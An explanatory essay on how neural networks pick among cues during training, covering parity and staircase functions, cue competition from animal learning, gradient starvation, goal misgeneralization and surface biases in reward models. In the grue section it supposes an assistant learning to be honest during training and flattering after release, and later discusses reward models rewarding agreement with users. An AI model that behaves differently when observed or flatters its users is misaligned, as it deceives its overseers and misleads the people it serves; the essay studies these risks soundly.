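If each bit is $+1$ or $-1$, parity becomes a product. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared two targets on strings of 30 bits. One was the product $x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$. The other was a staircase function:

$$S_{10}(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$$

A five-layer network learned the staircase almost perfectly but, with the same settings, made no progress on the product alone, even though the staircase contains that product as its last term. The term $x_1$ correlates with the staircase by itself, so gradient descent moves the network toward computing it. Once the network computes $x_1$, it needs only one more bit to compute $x_1x_2$, and each later term likewise adds one bit. Measurements during training showed that the network learned the terms in this order.

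Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turned this into a measure called the leap. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any one term adds when the target's terms are in the most favourable order. The staircase has leap 1, $z_1 + z_1z_2z_3z_4z_5$ has leap 4, and a product of ten variables has leap 10. They conjecture that an ordinary network learns a function of leap $k$ in about $d^{\max(k-1,\,1)}$ steps. With $d = 100$ input variables, this is about 100 steps for leap 1 and a million for leap 4, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They proved a version of this for two-layer networks under several technical restrictions. For leap 1, *The merged-staircase property* (2022) had already shown that the staircase structure is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for such networks to learn from a number of examples proportional to $d$.

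Many moral rules with exceptions are more like staircase functions than parity functions. An example is "keep a diagnosis private, unless the patient has agreed to share it, unless she has since withdrawn her agreement". The first clause alone gets most cases right, and each exception adds one new fact. The risk is that training stops before the network learns the exceptions. A network that has learned only the first clause earns most of the reward but gets the exceptional cases wrong.

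Trainers can add intermediate steps when the target doesn't supply them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. They trained one version only on the final answer, and for another they also supplied the slope of each line. The version given the slopes reached good accuracy within 2,500 training steps. With more images, the version trained only on the final answer made no visible progress in 20,000 steps.

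*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable learning bound for parity over all input bits when a language model writes out intermediate steps as text, and a much worse one when it answers directly. How much this helps reward training depends on whether the reward covers every step or only the final answer. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, analysed a one-layer transformer that multiplies bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one number remains. If every correct step earns a reward, a single policy-gradient update can teach the whole chain. If only the final answer earns a reward, the gradient again contains little information about the target. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own partial work also succeeds, but it learns one step per update. Lyu and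 colleagues conclude that the difference comes from which steps get feedback, and not just from the contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised learning. The design of their transformer also helps a good deal, since it restricts each step to the results of the one before.

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, found a case in which reward for the final answer was enough to get models to solve a problem they had been failing. They first trained transformers to predict text that encoded 50-bit parity problems. A quarter of the solutions showed the working, and the rest gave only the answer. After more than ten million examples, the models' most likely responses were still short and no more accurate than chance. Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning, and accuracy soon rose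 to 100% as the models began to show their working every time.

The models had learned the long method during the first stage and used it about a quarter of the time. Long answers were nearly always right, and short ones were guesses. In an idealised version, each round of reinforcement learning retrains the model on its own correct answers. These include all the long answers and half of the short ones, so the odds of a long answer double every round. One round raises the share of long answers from 25% to 40%, which is enough to make the most likely response a long one. The threshold is a third, because every long answer begins with the first input bit but only half of the short guesses do. Above that share, a model that has written the first bit is more likely to continue than to stop. Starting from a share of 1%, reaching the threshold takes six rounds, and starting from zero it never happens.

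Whether reinforcement learning works therefore depends on whether the model produces solutions that can be rewarded. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a task made of chained parities on which supervised fine-tuning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning fails, because the model almost never produces a complete solution. Revealing part of the solution helps because each remaining parity then involves fewer unknown bits.

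### Simple functions, and simple in which language

The order in which networks learn a staircase fits a wider pattern. Networks learn simple functions first and tend to prefer them when several functions fit the training data. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) repeatedly set a small network's parameters at random and recorded which yes-or-no function of seven bits it computed each time. Of the $2^{128}$ possible functions, highly compressible ones appeared many orders of magnitude more often than complex ones. Mingard and colleagues (2021) found that gradient descent tends to reach a given function about as often as random sampling does, counting only the samples that fit the training data. If so, much of this preference comes from the architecture, because simple functions take up more of its parameter space.

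Rahaman and colleagues (2019) trained networks on sums of sine waves and found that the networks fitted the slow waves before the fast ones, a tendency known as spectral bias. Abbe and colleagues mention a similar result for two-layer networks, and a finding that on many real datasets simple networks first fit a linear rule and then refine it. All this evidence comes from supervised learning or from untrained networks, mostly small ones. It makes it plausible that reward training also favours simple functions by default, but none of these studies tested that.

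A concept with a short description can still be complex for a network. Parity means whether the number of ones among some chosen bits is odd, and the rule is short in English or in any programming language. For a network, though, parity is about as complex as a function can be, because changing any one of the chosen bits changes the answer.

Nelson Goodman made a more general version of this point in 1955. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words imply different predictions about emeralds that people first examine after that date. Simplicity alone does not favour "green", because which word is simpler depends on the words a speaker starts with. A speaker brought up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which applies to blue things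 examined before the date and green things not examined by then, would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

An assistant can also learn grue-like concepts. The rule "be honest during training and flattering after release" earns the same reward in training as "always be honest", and it seems more complicated only if the basic terms include "honest" and "flattering".

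The same reversal happens with parity. Suppose a network receives the running products $x_1$, $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_2x_3$ and so on instead of the bits. The parity of the whole string would then be a single input, the easiest thing to learn, and the second bit, originally an input, would be the product of two inputs.

The length of a concept's shortest description can differ between two general-purpose programming languages by up to a constant, which is the length of a program that translates one into the other. That constant can easily be larger than the difference in length between honesty and a grue-like rival, so no neutral measure of simplicity guarantees that training will favour honesty. However, a given network's architecture and the features it has already learned act as its own language, and researchers can investigate which concepts are simple in that language.

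### Value judgements and human-like similarity

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) asked whether a learner that judges similarity much as humans do learns human values from reward more quickly, and makes fewer bad choices while learning.

The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Refuse to pay a taxi after it gives you a ride to work". For each of ten qualities, including morality, honesty and fairness, 20 people rated every action from 0 to 100. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were. The learner was a simple statistical predictor, not a neural network trained from end to end. It used a fixed table of similarities between the actions, which came from one of 20 language models or from the human similarity ratings.

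The similarity between two actions determines how much the reward for one affects the learner's prediction for the other. Suppose the learner has tried only stealing the quarter, which scored 40 points below neutral. If the similarity between stealing the quarter and refusing the fare is 0.8, the learner predicts that refusing the fare will score 32 points below neutral. If the similarity is 0.1, the learner predicts only 4 points below, and may well have to try refusing the fare to learn its actual score.

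In each of 1,000 rounds, the learner saw ten actions from a training set of 25, chose one, and received that action's rating, plus some noise, as its reward. Wynn and colleagues then tested it on the other 25 actions without further learning. They counted any choice rated below 50 as bad. As a control, they built a table in which actions are similar if their descriptions have similar lengths, and added a task in which the reward depends on description length.

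| What earns reward | Similarities used | Mean score while learning | Bad choices while learning | Mean score on new actions | Bad choices on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | Human | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| Morality | Length | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |
| Honesty | Human | 81.3 | 35 | 71.9 | 75 |
| Honesty | Length | 45.1 | 633 | 47.9 | 547 |
| Length | Human | 70.2 | 72 | 48.3 | 476 |
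| Length | Length | 80.4 | 31 | 44.3 | 531 |

While learning, each table of similarities did best on its own kind of task. Human-like similarities are therefore not better for learning in general. (On new actions the length table did poorly even at predicting length, which Wynn and colleagues put down to its sensitivity to how they split the actions.)

But almost any representation of meaning should do better than length on morality, so the comparison among the 20 language models is more informative. For morality, the rank correlation between how human-like a model's similarities were and the score on new actions was 0.63. It was 0.77 when Wynn and colleagues compared only the similarities between training actions and new ones, which their theory predicted would matter most. For honesty, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.60. For how difficult an action is, more human-like similarities didn't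 improve scores on new actions, perhaps because difficulty varies so much from person to person.

The evidence on safety during learning is weaker. For honesty, the correlation with the score during learning was only 0.08. For morality, learners with more human-like similarities made slightly more bad choices, although Wynn and colleagues report that most of these were just under the cutoff and that severe ones became rarer.

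Language models with more human-like similarities might get better results only because they are better models overall. Wynn and colleagues partly address this, because moving any one model's similarities gradually towards the human ones improved its results. A more serious problem is that people may rate stealing and fare-dodging as similar partly because both are wrong. In that case the human ratings already contain some of the moral judgement that the learner is supposed to acquire, and the experiment shows that values are easy to learn for a system that already partly has them. A language model trained on human text may be in a similar position. When Wynn and colleagues gave nine chat models the task in words, most averaged fewer than one immoral choice per run, which left almost no room for learning.

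### Concepts before values

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. It cites a finding from developmental psychology that young children who watch someone pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one think the tall glass holds more. An adult and a child who both want a fair division can still disagree about whether they have one, because the child lacks the concept of volume.

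A child who is praised for pouring equal shares into identical glasses can earn that praise every time by matching the heights of the liquid. The praise makes the child more eager to share fairly, but it doesn't teach the concept of volume.

Two speakers who use the same words may not share a concept. Rane and colleagues take this point from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing "gavagai" from a speaker pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "temporal stage of a rabbit", and the speaker's behaviour fits all three. Rane and colleagues want AI systems to ground their words in something like human experience and to settle misunderstandings through interaction, as people do. Researchers pursuing a related agenda hope to work out how people learn trust and honesty, and then to reproduce that process in machines. Shallow Review's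 *Human inductive biases* puts the effort behind this agenda at about four full-time researchers.

A child may learn a concept and its use in fairness together, so the claim that concepts must come first seems too strong. If the adult also rewards fair shares in glasses of different shapes, the child has a reason to discover volume. The parity results suggest that learning them together would fail when the missing concept combines many features, none of which predicts the reward on its own. Understanding a concept also doesn't guarantee sharing the value, since someone can understand volume and still take more than a fair share.

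### Are human values natural categories?

The natural abstractions hypothesis, associated with the researcher John Wentworth, holds that the world is structured so that very different minds converge on the same categories. If every capable learner did end up with roughly the human set of concepts, trainers would need to worry much less about missing ones. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons for doubt. There may be many workable ways to divide up the world, and the human way reflects human needs and brains. Other concepts may be more useful for hard tasks. The true structure of the world may also be foreign to human thinking, so that a better model of it would be less human.

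According to the essay, advanced systems will probably keep the human categories for everyday objects such as dogs and chairs, since there may be no better way to predict what people call a dog than to use the features that people use. Theoretical concepts, by the essay's account, will probably change, as those of physics have since ancient Greece. Some concepts, such as the pawn in chess, exist only because of a purpose, since nobody would sort pieces of wood that way without already having the game.

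Value judgements seem to rest partly on natural concepts and partly on human conventions. Tracking whether a speaker believes what she says helps to predict human conversation, so that part of honesty looks natural. Whether a polite evasion counts as dishonest, or how much an adviser has to volunteer, looks more like a convention that people set up for their own purposes and that differs between cultures. A learner without those purposes might never draw the line in the same place.

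The measurements by Wynn and colleagues give little support to the strong version of the hypothesis. Across the 20 language models, the correlation with human similarity ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. GPT-4 had the highest, but some small models scored higher than one of its later versions. Noise in the ratings may explain part of the gap between the models and people, and these models are now old. But all of them had learned from human language, which should make them more likely to agree with people than an arbitrary learner would be.

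Language models can learn human concepts even if the hypothesis is false, however. They learn about pawns because people write about chess, and they can learn about white lies in the same way. Trainers need the base model to represent the human concept well enough, including in unusual cases, for reward to act on it. Even if honesty were a fully natural concept, reward could still instil the concept of what the rater believes instead, because that is just as natural.

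## When several cues predict the reward

In real training data, many features of an answer predict reward. A true answer may also be long, confident and agreeable to the person who asked. Each of these features is a cue, and a network can come to rely on any mixture of cues that predict the same reward. Decades before anyone trained a deep network, psychologists found that when animals learn about one cue, this can reduce their learning about another that predicts the same reward. This effect is called cue competition. One error-correcting rule explains much of what they saw, and gradient descent applies the same rule to the simplest neural networks.

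### Cue competition in animals

Ivan Pavlov described overshadowing in 1927. This is when an animal learns less about a cue because another cue accompanies it. In one experiment, a dog repeatedly felt a touch and a cooling of the skin together, just before something that made it salivate. Afterwards, the touch alone made the dog salivate, but the cooling alone had almost no effect, even though dogs learn about cooling well when it is the only signal.

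Leon Kamin reported blocking in 1969. One group of rats first learned that a noise predicted a foot shock. This group and a control group then received the noise together with a light, followed by a shock. When Kamin tested the light alone, the control rats showed strong fear of it and the pretrained rats showed little. Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016) explain in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* that mere co-occurrence could not account for the difference, because both groups had experienced the light with the shock equally often. Kamin proposed that animals learn only when an outcome surprises them, and the pretrained rats already expected the shock when they heard the noise.

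Herbert Jenkins and Robert Sainsbury demonstrated the feature-positive effect in the late 1960s. They showed pigeons two displays that were identical except for a small extra mark on one. When pecking at the marked display earned food, the birds soon pecked only at that one, but when pecking at the unmarked display earned food, most birds kept pecking at both. The two tasks contain the same information, but the presence of a feature is much easier to learn about than its absence.

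### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned Kamin's idea into an equation. After each trial, the strength $V_X$ of the association between a cue X and the outcome changes by

$$\Delta V_X = \alpha_X\,\beta\,\Big(\lambda - \sum V\Big)$$

Here $\alpha_X$ is the salience of the cue (how noticeable it is), $\beta$ is a learning rate for the outcome, and $\lambda$ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support. The sum covers every cue present on the trial, so the bracket is the difference between what happened and what all the cues together predicted. Cues compete because they share this one error. (The rule gives a cue the same salience whatever outcome follows it, although animals in fact learn some pairings of cue and outcome more readily than others.)

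Suppose two cues with saliences 0.4 and 0.1 always appear together, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are both 1. On the first trial the error is 1, so the strong cue gains 0.4 and the weak one 0.1. The error is now 0.5, so on the second trial they gain 0.2 and 0.05. The strong cue gains four times as much as the weak one on every trial, so their strengths approach 0.8 and 0.2 as the error shrinks towards 0. If the weak cue had appeared alone, its strength would have passed 0.9 after 22 trials and continued towards 1.

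Blocking is the extreme case. If earlier training has already brought cue A to a strength of 1, adding a new cue X gives an error of $1 - (1 + 0) = 0$, so X gains no strength however many trials follow. If the earlier training was incomplete, X can still gain a little. For example, if A has a salience of 0.4, it reaches a strength of 0.92 after five trials alone. If X, with a salience of 0.1, is then added, the two cues share the remaining 0.08, and X ends below 0.02 instead of at the 0.2 it would reach if both were trained together from the start.

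The rule also explains part of the feature-positive effect. Suppose the display and the mark are separate cues, each with salience 0.1 and no initial associative strength. When the marked display earns food, one rewarded trial raises the strength of both cues to 0.1. An unrewarded trial with the plain display then lowers the display to 0.09 but leaves the mark at 0.1, so the mark already adds 0.1 to the prediction. When the plain display earns food instead, the first rewarded trial raises only the display to 0.1. The mark changes on the next trial, when the marked display goes unrewarded, and the error of −0.1 moves it by only −0.01. The mark can't signal the absence of food until the animal expects food. This explains why the second task is learned more slowly, but not why the pigeons failed it outright, since the rule solves both tasks with enough trials.

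For networks, the asymmetry depends on how the input encodes absence. In the pigeon example, a missing mark contributes zero. If the network instead receives −1 for a missing feature and +1 for a present one, the two tasks are equally hard. Using rewards to teach an assistant to leave out unfounded claims is therefore harder than teaching it to include something, but only if its internal features represent what is present and not what is missing.

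### The same rule as gradient descent

A linear network predicts $p = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is the strength of the signal from cue $i$ (zero if the cue is absent) and $w_i$ is an adjustable weight. Training on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda - p)^2$ with step size $\eta$ changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\, x_i\,(\lambda - p)$$

The cue contributes $V_i = w_i x_i$ to the prediction, so its contribution changes by $\eta\, x_i^2\,(\lambda - p)$. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with $\eta\, x_i^2$ in place of $\alpha_i\beta$. Salience is therefore proportional to the square of the signal's strength, so a cue with salience 0.4 has a signal only twice as strong as a cue with salience 0.1. For the same reason, the toy assistant's belief signal, which was three times as strong as its truth signal, outweighed it nine to one.

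In policy-gradient training, the reward minus the baseline acts as the shared error. Once an assistant earns full reward by saying what its raters believe, training no longer updates it to rely on truth, even if truth predicts the reward equally well.

### Fifteen failures to find blocking

The evidence that animals follow the rule is less certain than textbooks long implied. Maes and colleagues ran fifteen experiments to try to establish a reliable blocking procedure for rodents. They used mice and several strains of rat, in laboratories in Belgium and California, with shock as the outcome in some experiments and food in others. One group learned that cue A predicted the outcome, while a control group learned the same about a different cue, B. Both groups then received A and X together before the outcome, and the researchers tested X alone. None of the experiments found blocking, which would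 have appeared as a significantly weaker response to X in the group first trained on A.

The last experiment copied a published study in detail. Maes and colleagues registered the plan in advance and used 60 rats, which gave them a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect of the published size, but the groups didn't differ. Across all fifteen experiments, the data were nearly eight times as likely if blocking had no effect as if it had one. Maes and colleagues suggested that journals' preference for positive results had made blocking look more dependable than it is.

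Fabian Soto replied that recent theories of learning predict most of these failures. His argument depends on what the animal treats as a cue. Radulescu, Niv and Ballard (2019), in *Holistic Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a person who learns that a red square with a vertical stripe is a "dax". She will expect a red circle to be a dax too if she credits redness, squareness and the stripe separately, but not if she credits only the whole object. The Rescorla–Wagner rule assumes that animals credit each cue separately. If an animal instead treats A and X together as a new whole, what it knows about A doesn't carry over, so the outcome is surprising again and blocking weakens.

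Soto argues in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* that animals are more likely to do this when A and X are similar, for example two sounds. Ten of the fifteen experiments used cues from the same sense. In three others, the control animals barely responded to X, which left no room for blocking to weaken the response. The remaining two tested whether a light would block a tone in mice, and Soto suspected that the mice found the tone much more noticeable than the light.

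Maes, Krypotos and colleagues disputed Soto's explanation in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*. They cited many published cases of blocking between cues from the same sense, as well as their own training records. If their animals had treated the compound as something new, responding should have dropped when X joined A. It dropped in only two of the five same-sense experiments with such records, and not significantly. They also estimated that each of the ten experiments covered by Soto's explanation had at least a 70% chance of detecting an effect. If the chance were exactly 70%, all ten would miss the effect about six times in a million. These figures rely on published effect sizes, which would be too large if journals favour positive results.

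Both sides accept that blocking is real, and Soto is right that the case for cue competition never depended on blocking alone. But the other effects vary too. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) list conditions under which overshadowing fades in animals that learn to fear a cue, including long training and a weak relation between cue and outcome. The Rescorla–Wagner rule doesn't predict the effect of long training, because its 80–20 split stops changing once the error reaches zero. Beckers, Miller and colleagues, in *Reasoning Rats*, found that blocking in rats depends on constraints of causal inference, such as whether the effects of causes add up. Rats that have learned that two cues together bring no more than either alone reportedly show less blocking, which makes sense because an unchanged outcome is then weak evidence about whether X is also a cause. A fixed error-correcting rule doesn't include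 such reasoning. The rule is exact for a linear network whatever rats do, so the dispute matters mainly for arguments from animals to more complicated learners.

### Gradient starvation

Deep networks usually train on a different error, the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability the network assigns to the right answer. This loss produces its own form of cue competition, which *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named gradient starvation after finding that features which appear often within a class slow the learning of rarer ones.

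Each example changes the network's weights in proportion to $1/(1+e^{m})$, where $m$ is the margin by which the network already favours the right answer. At the start $m$ is zero and the factor is 0.5. If an easy cue has raised the margin to 5, the factor is 0.0067, so the network learns a second cue in the same examples about 75 times more slowly than it would have at the start. Unlike the Rescorla–Wagner error, the factor never reaches zero, but the network may still learn almost nothing about the second cue.

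*Gradient Starvation* (2020) trains a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of data points arranged as interlocking crescents. If the crescents overlap slightly in the horizontal direction, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both the horizontal and the vertical position. If a small shift lets a straight line separate them by a narrow margin, the network relies on the horizontal position and ignores the vertical one, even though it is just as informative as before. Longer training, other optimisers and several standard regularisation methods didn't restore the curved boundary.

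The paper also proves that making one feature stronger reduces the network's final response to a weaker one. The proof covers classification into two classes, with two features whose learning is slightly coupled, and assumes that the network behaves as a linear function of its parameters throughout training. The paper proposes spectral decoupling as a remedy, which penalises large outputs instead of large weights. This holds back the strong feature so the network can also learn the weak one, and it restored the curved boundary on the crescents. Starvation can help, though, when the dominant feature is the right one, because ignoring the rest protects the network from learning noise.

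This applies to training with feedback because the Bradley-Terry loss for reward models has the same form, with the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers as the margin. If a reward model can already rank most pairs by length, it learns little else from those pairs. Pairs in which the better answer is shorter continue to change its weights, so what it learns depends heavily on how many of them the data contain.

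### Availability against predictiveness

In all these cases, the preferred cue predicted the outcome at least as well as the other. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) asked whether a network would rely on a less predictive cue because it is easier to extract. Shortcut learning is reliance on a cue that works on the training data but fails elsewhere. For instance, networks that classify photographs tend to rely on texture, whereas people rely on shape, so a network may label a hairless cat with wrinkled skin as an elephant.

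To separate how well a cue predicts from how easy it is to extract, Hermann and colleagues built artificial datasets from two hidden features. The core feature indicated the right class 90% of the time. The shortcut was no more accurate, but they could make it easier to extract by amplifying its signal in the input. Since the best possible classifier would also use the shortcut to some extent, they counted only reliance beyond that level as bias.

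When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one, the shortcut. With enough amplification, they relied on it even when it was the worse predictor. A shortcut that was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the signal strength produced a clear bias, which grew with the number of layers. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard image network, ResNet-18, also tended to rely on the object that covered more of the picture, even when the smaller object's colour predicted the class better.

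Linear networks showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. The linear learner in the Rescorla–Wagner example gave the stronger cue 80% of the association, but its two cues always occurred together. Every split that added up to 1 therefore predicted the reward perfectly, and the learner kept the split that salience had produced. Hermann and colleagues' features sometimes disagreed, so only one weighting fits the data best, and a linear network trained for long enough will find it however strong the signals are. Nonlinear networks kept favouring the more available cue even when the data counted against it. The rule from animal learning therefore understates the problem for deep networks, and some disagreement between cues in the training data may not be enough to correct it.

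Hermann and colleagues support this with a theoretical analysis of very wide two-layer networks. The analysis relies on several approximations, and in it the bias appears in networks with a common nonlinear unit but not in linear ones. In practice, availability is also harder to separate from predictiveness than in their datasets, where the experimenters set both. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured a shortcut's availability from data, and the measured value rose with the shortcut's correlation with the label.

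### When the learner chooses its own actions

The networks discussed so far learned from labelled examples. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) showed a similar failure in agents trained by policy gradients. One agent played CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward.

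The researchers then ran a cue-conflict test by moving the coin. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its trainers didn't intend. The test doesn't show which rival concept the agents had learned, since "keep going right" and "reach the final wall" would produce much the same behaviour.

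Putting the coin in random places in even a small percentage of the training levels made the failure much less common. The shared error may explain why so few levels are enough. Suppose 3 levels in every 100 have a displaced coin. An agent that always runs to the end earns the full reward in the other 97, where rewards match expectations and produce almost no update. Nearly all the remaining updates come from those three levels. The agent must still reach the displaced coin sometimes for training to reinforce going to it, which in CoinRun can happen by accident. An assistant that almost never contradicts its raters would rarely produce a contradiction for training to reinforce.

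In another of their experiments, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, they mostly went to the gem, as if they cared about colour more than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and testing them on more than 10 million episodes.

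The researchers attribute the agents' apparent preference for yellow to their having learned to find the goal through just one of a digital image's red, green and blue channels. Which channel they used was arbitrary. Retraining with only the random seed changed, which sets such things as the starting parameters, could change the preference. A few seeds produced agents that behaved quite unlike the rest on unfamiliar choices, although all the agents had learned to reach the training goal.

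A single training run is therefore weak evidence about what a reward instils, because the next run may favour a different cue. The network may also use cues other than the ones researchers compare. Here, the researchers compared colour with shape, but the agents were sorting objects by something that neither word describes.

### Surface cues in reward models

A language model's answers contain many more cues than a maze does, and these cues occur together in the preference data used to train reward models. For example, when people choose the more informative answer, they are usually choosing the longer one too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five reward models relied on such cues. Four were recent and close to the state of the art, and the fifth was an older model based on the DeBERTa network.

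To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues took school mathematics problems and gave reward models a wrong answer (about 180 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (170 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (480 words). A model that judged by correctness would prefer each correct version to the wrong answer equally often. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length but usually picked the padded correct answer over the wrong one, so its choices depended mostly on length. The developers of several newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, but these models penalised length and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

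How confident an answer sounded also affected its score. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy at choosing it fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong and only one was hedged, every model scored the unhedged one significantly higher. Reinforcement learning on such scores would encourage an assistant to sound certain whether or not it is.

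To measure agreement, they used only questions that a reward model had judged correctly on its own. They then added a user's suggestion to each question and recorded how often the model agreed with it. A model whose judgements did not change would agree with all of the correct suggestions and none of the wrong ones.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a correct suggestion |
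|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The AllenAI model is the clearest case of agreement as a cue, since it almost never rejected a correct suggestion and accepted most wrong ones. The DeBERTa figures are harder to interpret because the model accepted correct suggestions no more often than wrong ones, so perhaps any suggestion disrupted its judgement. The two Skywork-Qwen models had the same reward training, but the smaller one accepted wrong suggestions almost twice as often, which suggests that the underlying network affects how much weight the cue gets.

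The five reward models have learned more than surface cues. They averaged 70% on RewardBench2, a general test of whether they can pick the better answer. As in overshadowing, quality and the surface cues share the association with reward, and when the two conflict, the surface cue determines which answer scores higher.

### How far corrections work

Fein and colleagues tried to remove individual cues from trained reward models. For hedging, they averaged a model's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction in which the model represents hedging. They then subtracted the activations' component along that direction before the model computed its score. They did the same for length, using padded and concise answers.

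This worked for length and hedging. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and reward on unrelated prompts fell from 0.61 to 0.07. With the hedging direction removed, each reward model still scored direct answers higher on questions it judged correctly, and scored hedged answers higher on questions it judged incorrectly, which is roughly what one would want. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, with the corrections combined. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Fein and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning against the corrected scores, so it is unknown how much of the improvement would carry over to a trained assistant.

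Removing the direction for agreement also made the models less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but this always had a side effect, such as making them reject correct ones as well. This is probably because users are often right, so agreeing with them is a partly valid cue to a good answer, and the reward model represents the two together. Data in which users are wrong as often as they are right might separate them, but ordinary preference data aren't balanced in this way.

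Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, correct the reward model during training instead. (By "inductive bias" they mean surface cues in the data, not a learner's tendency to favour some solutions.) Their objective is to maximise

$$I(\text{preference};\ \text{answers}) \;-\; \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\ \text{bias attribute})$$

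Here "preference" is the reward model's prediction of which answer people will choose. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells you about another, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Earlier methods mostly removed straight-line correlations with length, whereas mutual information captures any kind of dependence. A second, small network predicts the attribute from the reward model's internal activations, and training makes those activations less useful for that prediction. Li and colleagues report that this reduced biases towards length, agreement and formatting, and that language models trained against the corrected rewards did better on a range of benchmarks.

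Even a perfect correction of this kind would remove some of the reward for quality when quality and the attribute are actually correlated. A thorough answer is usually longer than a careless one, so a score that is independent of length can't fully reward thoroughness. Developers can also overcorrect, as the newer models' bias against long answers shows.

Both methods also require trainers to know which cue to remove. Fein and colleagues found that reward models respond not only to familiar cues but also to the writing styles of particular language models, favouring some and penalising others. They believe nobody had measured this sensitivity before. The correlation between style and reward was only about 0.1 on average but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. They class this bias, along with agreement, as too tangled for a simple correction. Finding unknown cues automatically is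 difficult because one cue can hide another. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports that, in tests on bird photographs, its measure of availability cannot detect a shortcut that the network learns later than another.

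## Associations that animals learn readily and associations they resist

The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives each cue the same salience for every outcome. This follows an older assumption called equipotentiality, that an animal can link any cue, response and reward about equally well. The psychologist Gregory Kimble wrote in 1956 that trainers could condition just about any activity an animal is capable of and attach it to anything the animal can perceive. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), Breland and Breland, who trained animals for a living, listed three beliefs that this view depends on and that they had given up: that an animal comes to training as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that all responses are about equally conditionable to all stimuli.

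Experiments over the next two decades found several limits on what animals learn, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. Animals barely link some cues with some outcomes, however reliably the outcome follows the cue. Some behaviours hardly increase when a particular reward follows them. Some trained behaviours deteriorate even while they are still rewarded.

### Taste with illness, light and noise with shock

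Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats saccharin-flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever they licked it. The researchers then made some of the rats ill, with x-rays or an injection of lithium chloride, and gave others an electric shock to the feet. After several trials, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse.

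If rats noticed taste more while drinking, that would explain what the ill rats did, but the shocked rats should then also have learned mainly about taste. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, too, the cues would divide the association in the same way after either outcome, because changing the outcome alters only $\beta$ and the shared error, which are the same for both cues. If taste took 80% of the association after illness, it would also take 80% after shock. To fit the results, the rule needs a separate salience for each combination of cue and outcome.

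Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, considers the study important because of this crossed design. He knows of no earlier work on biological limits to learning that had a convincing one. He adds that the result shows just as much about light, noise and shock as about taste and illness, although people usually remember it as showing that taste and illness are special.

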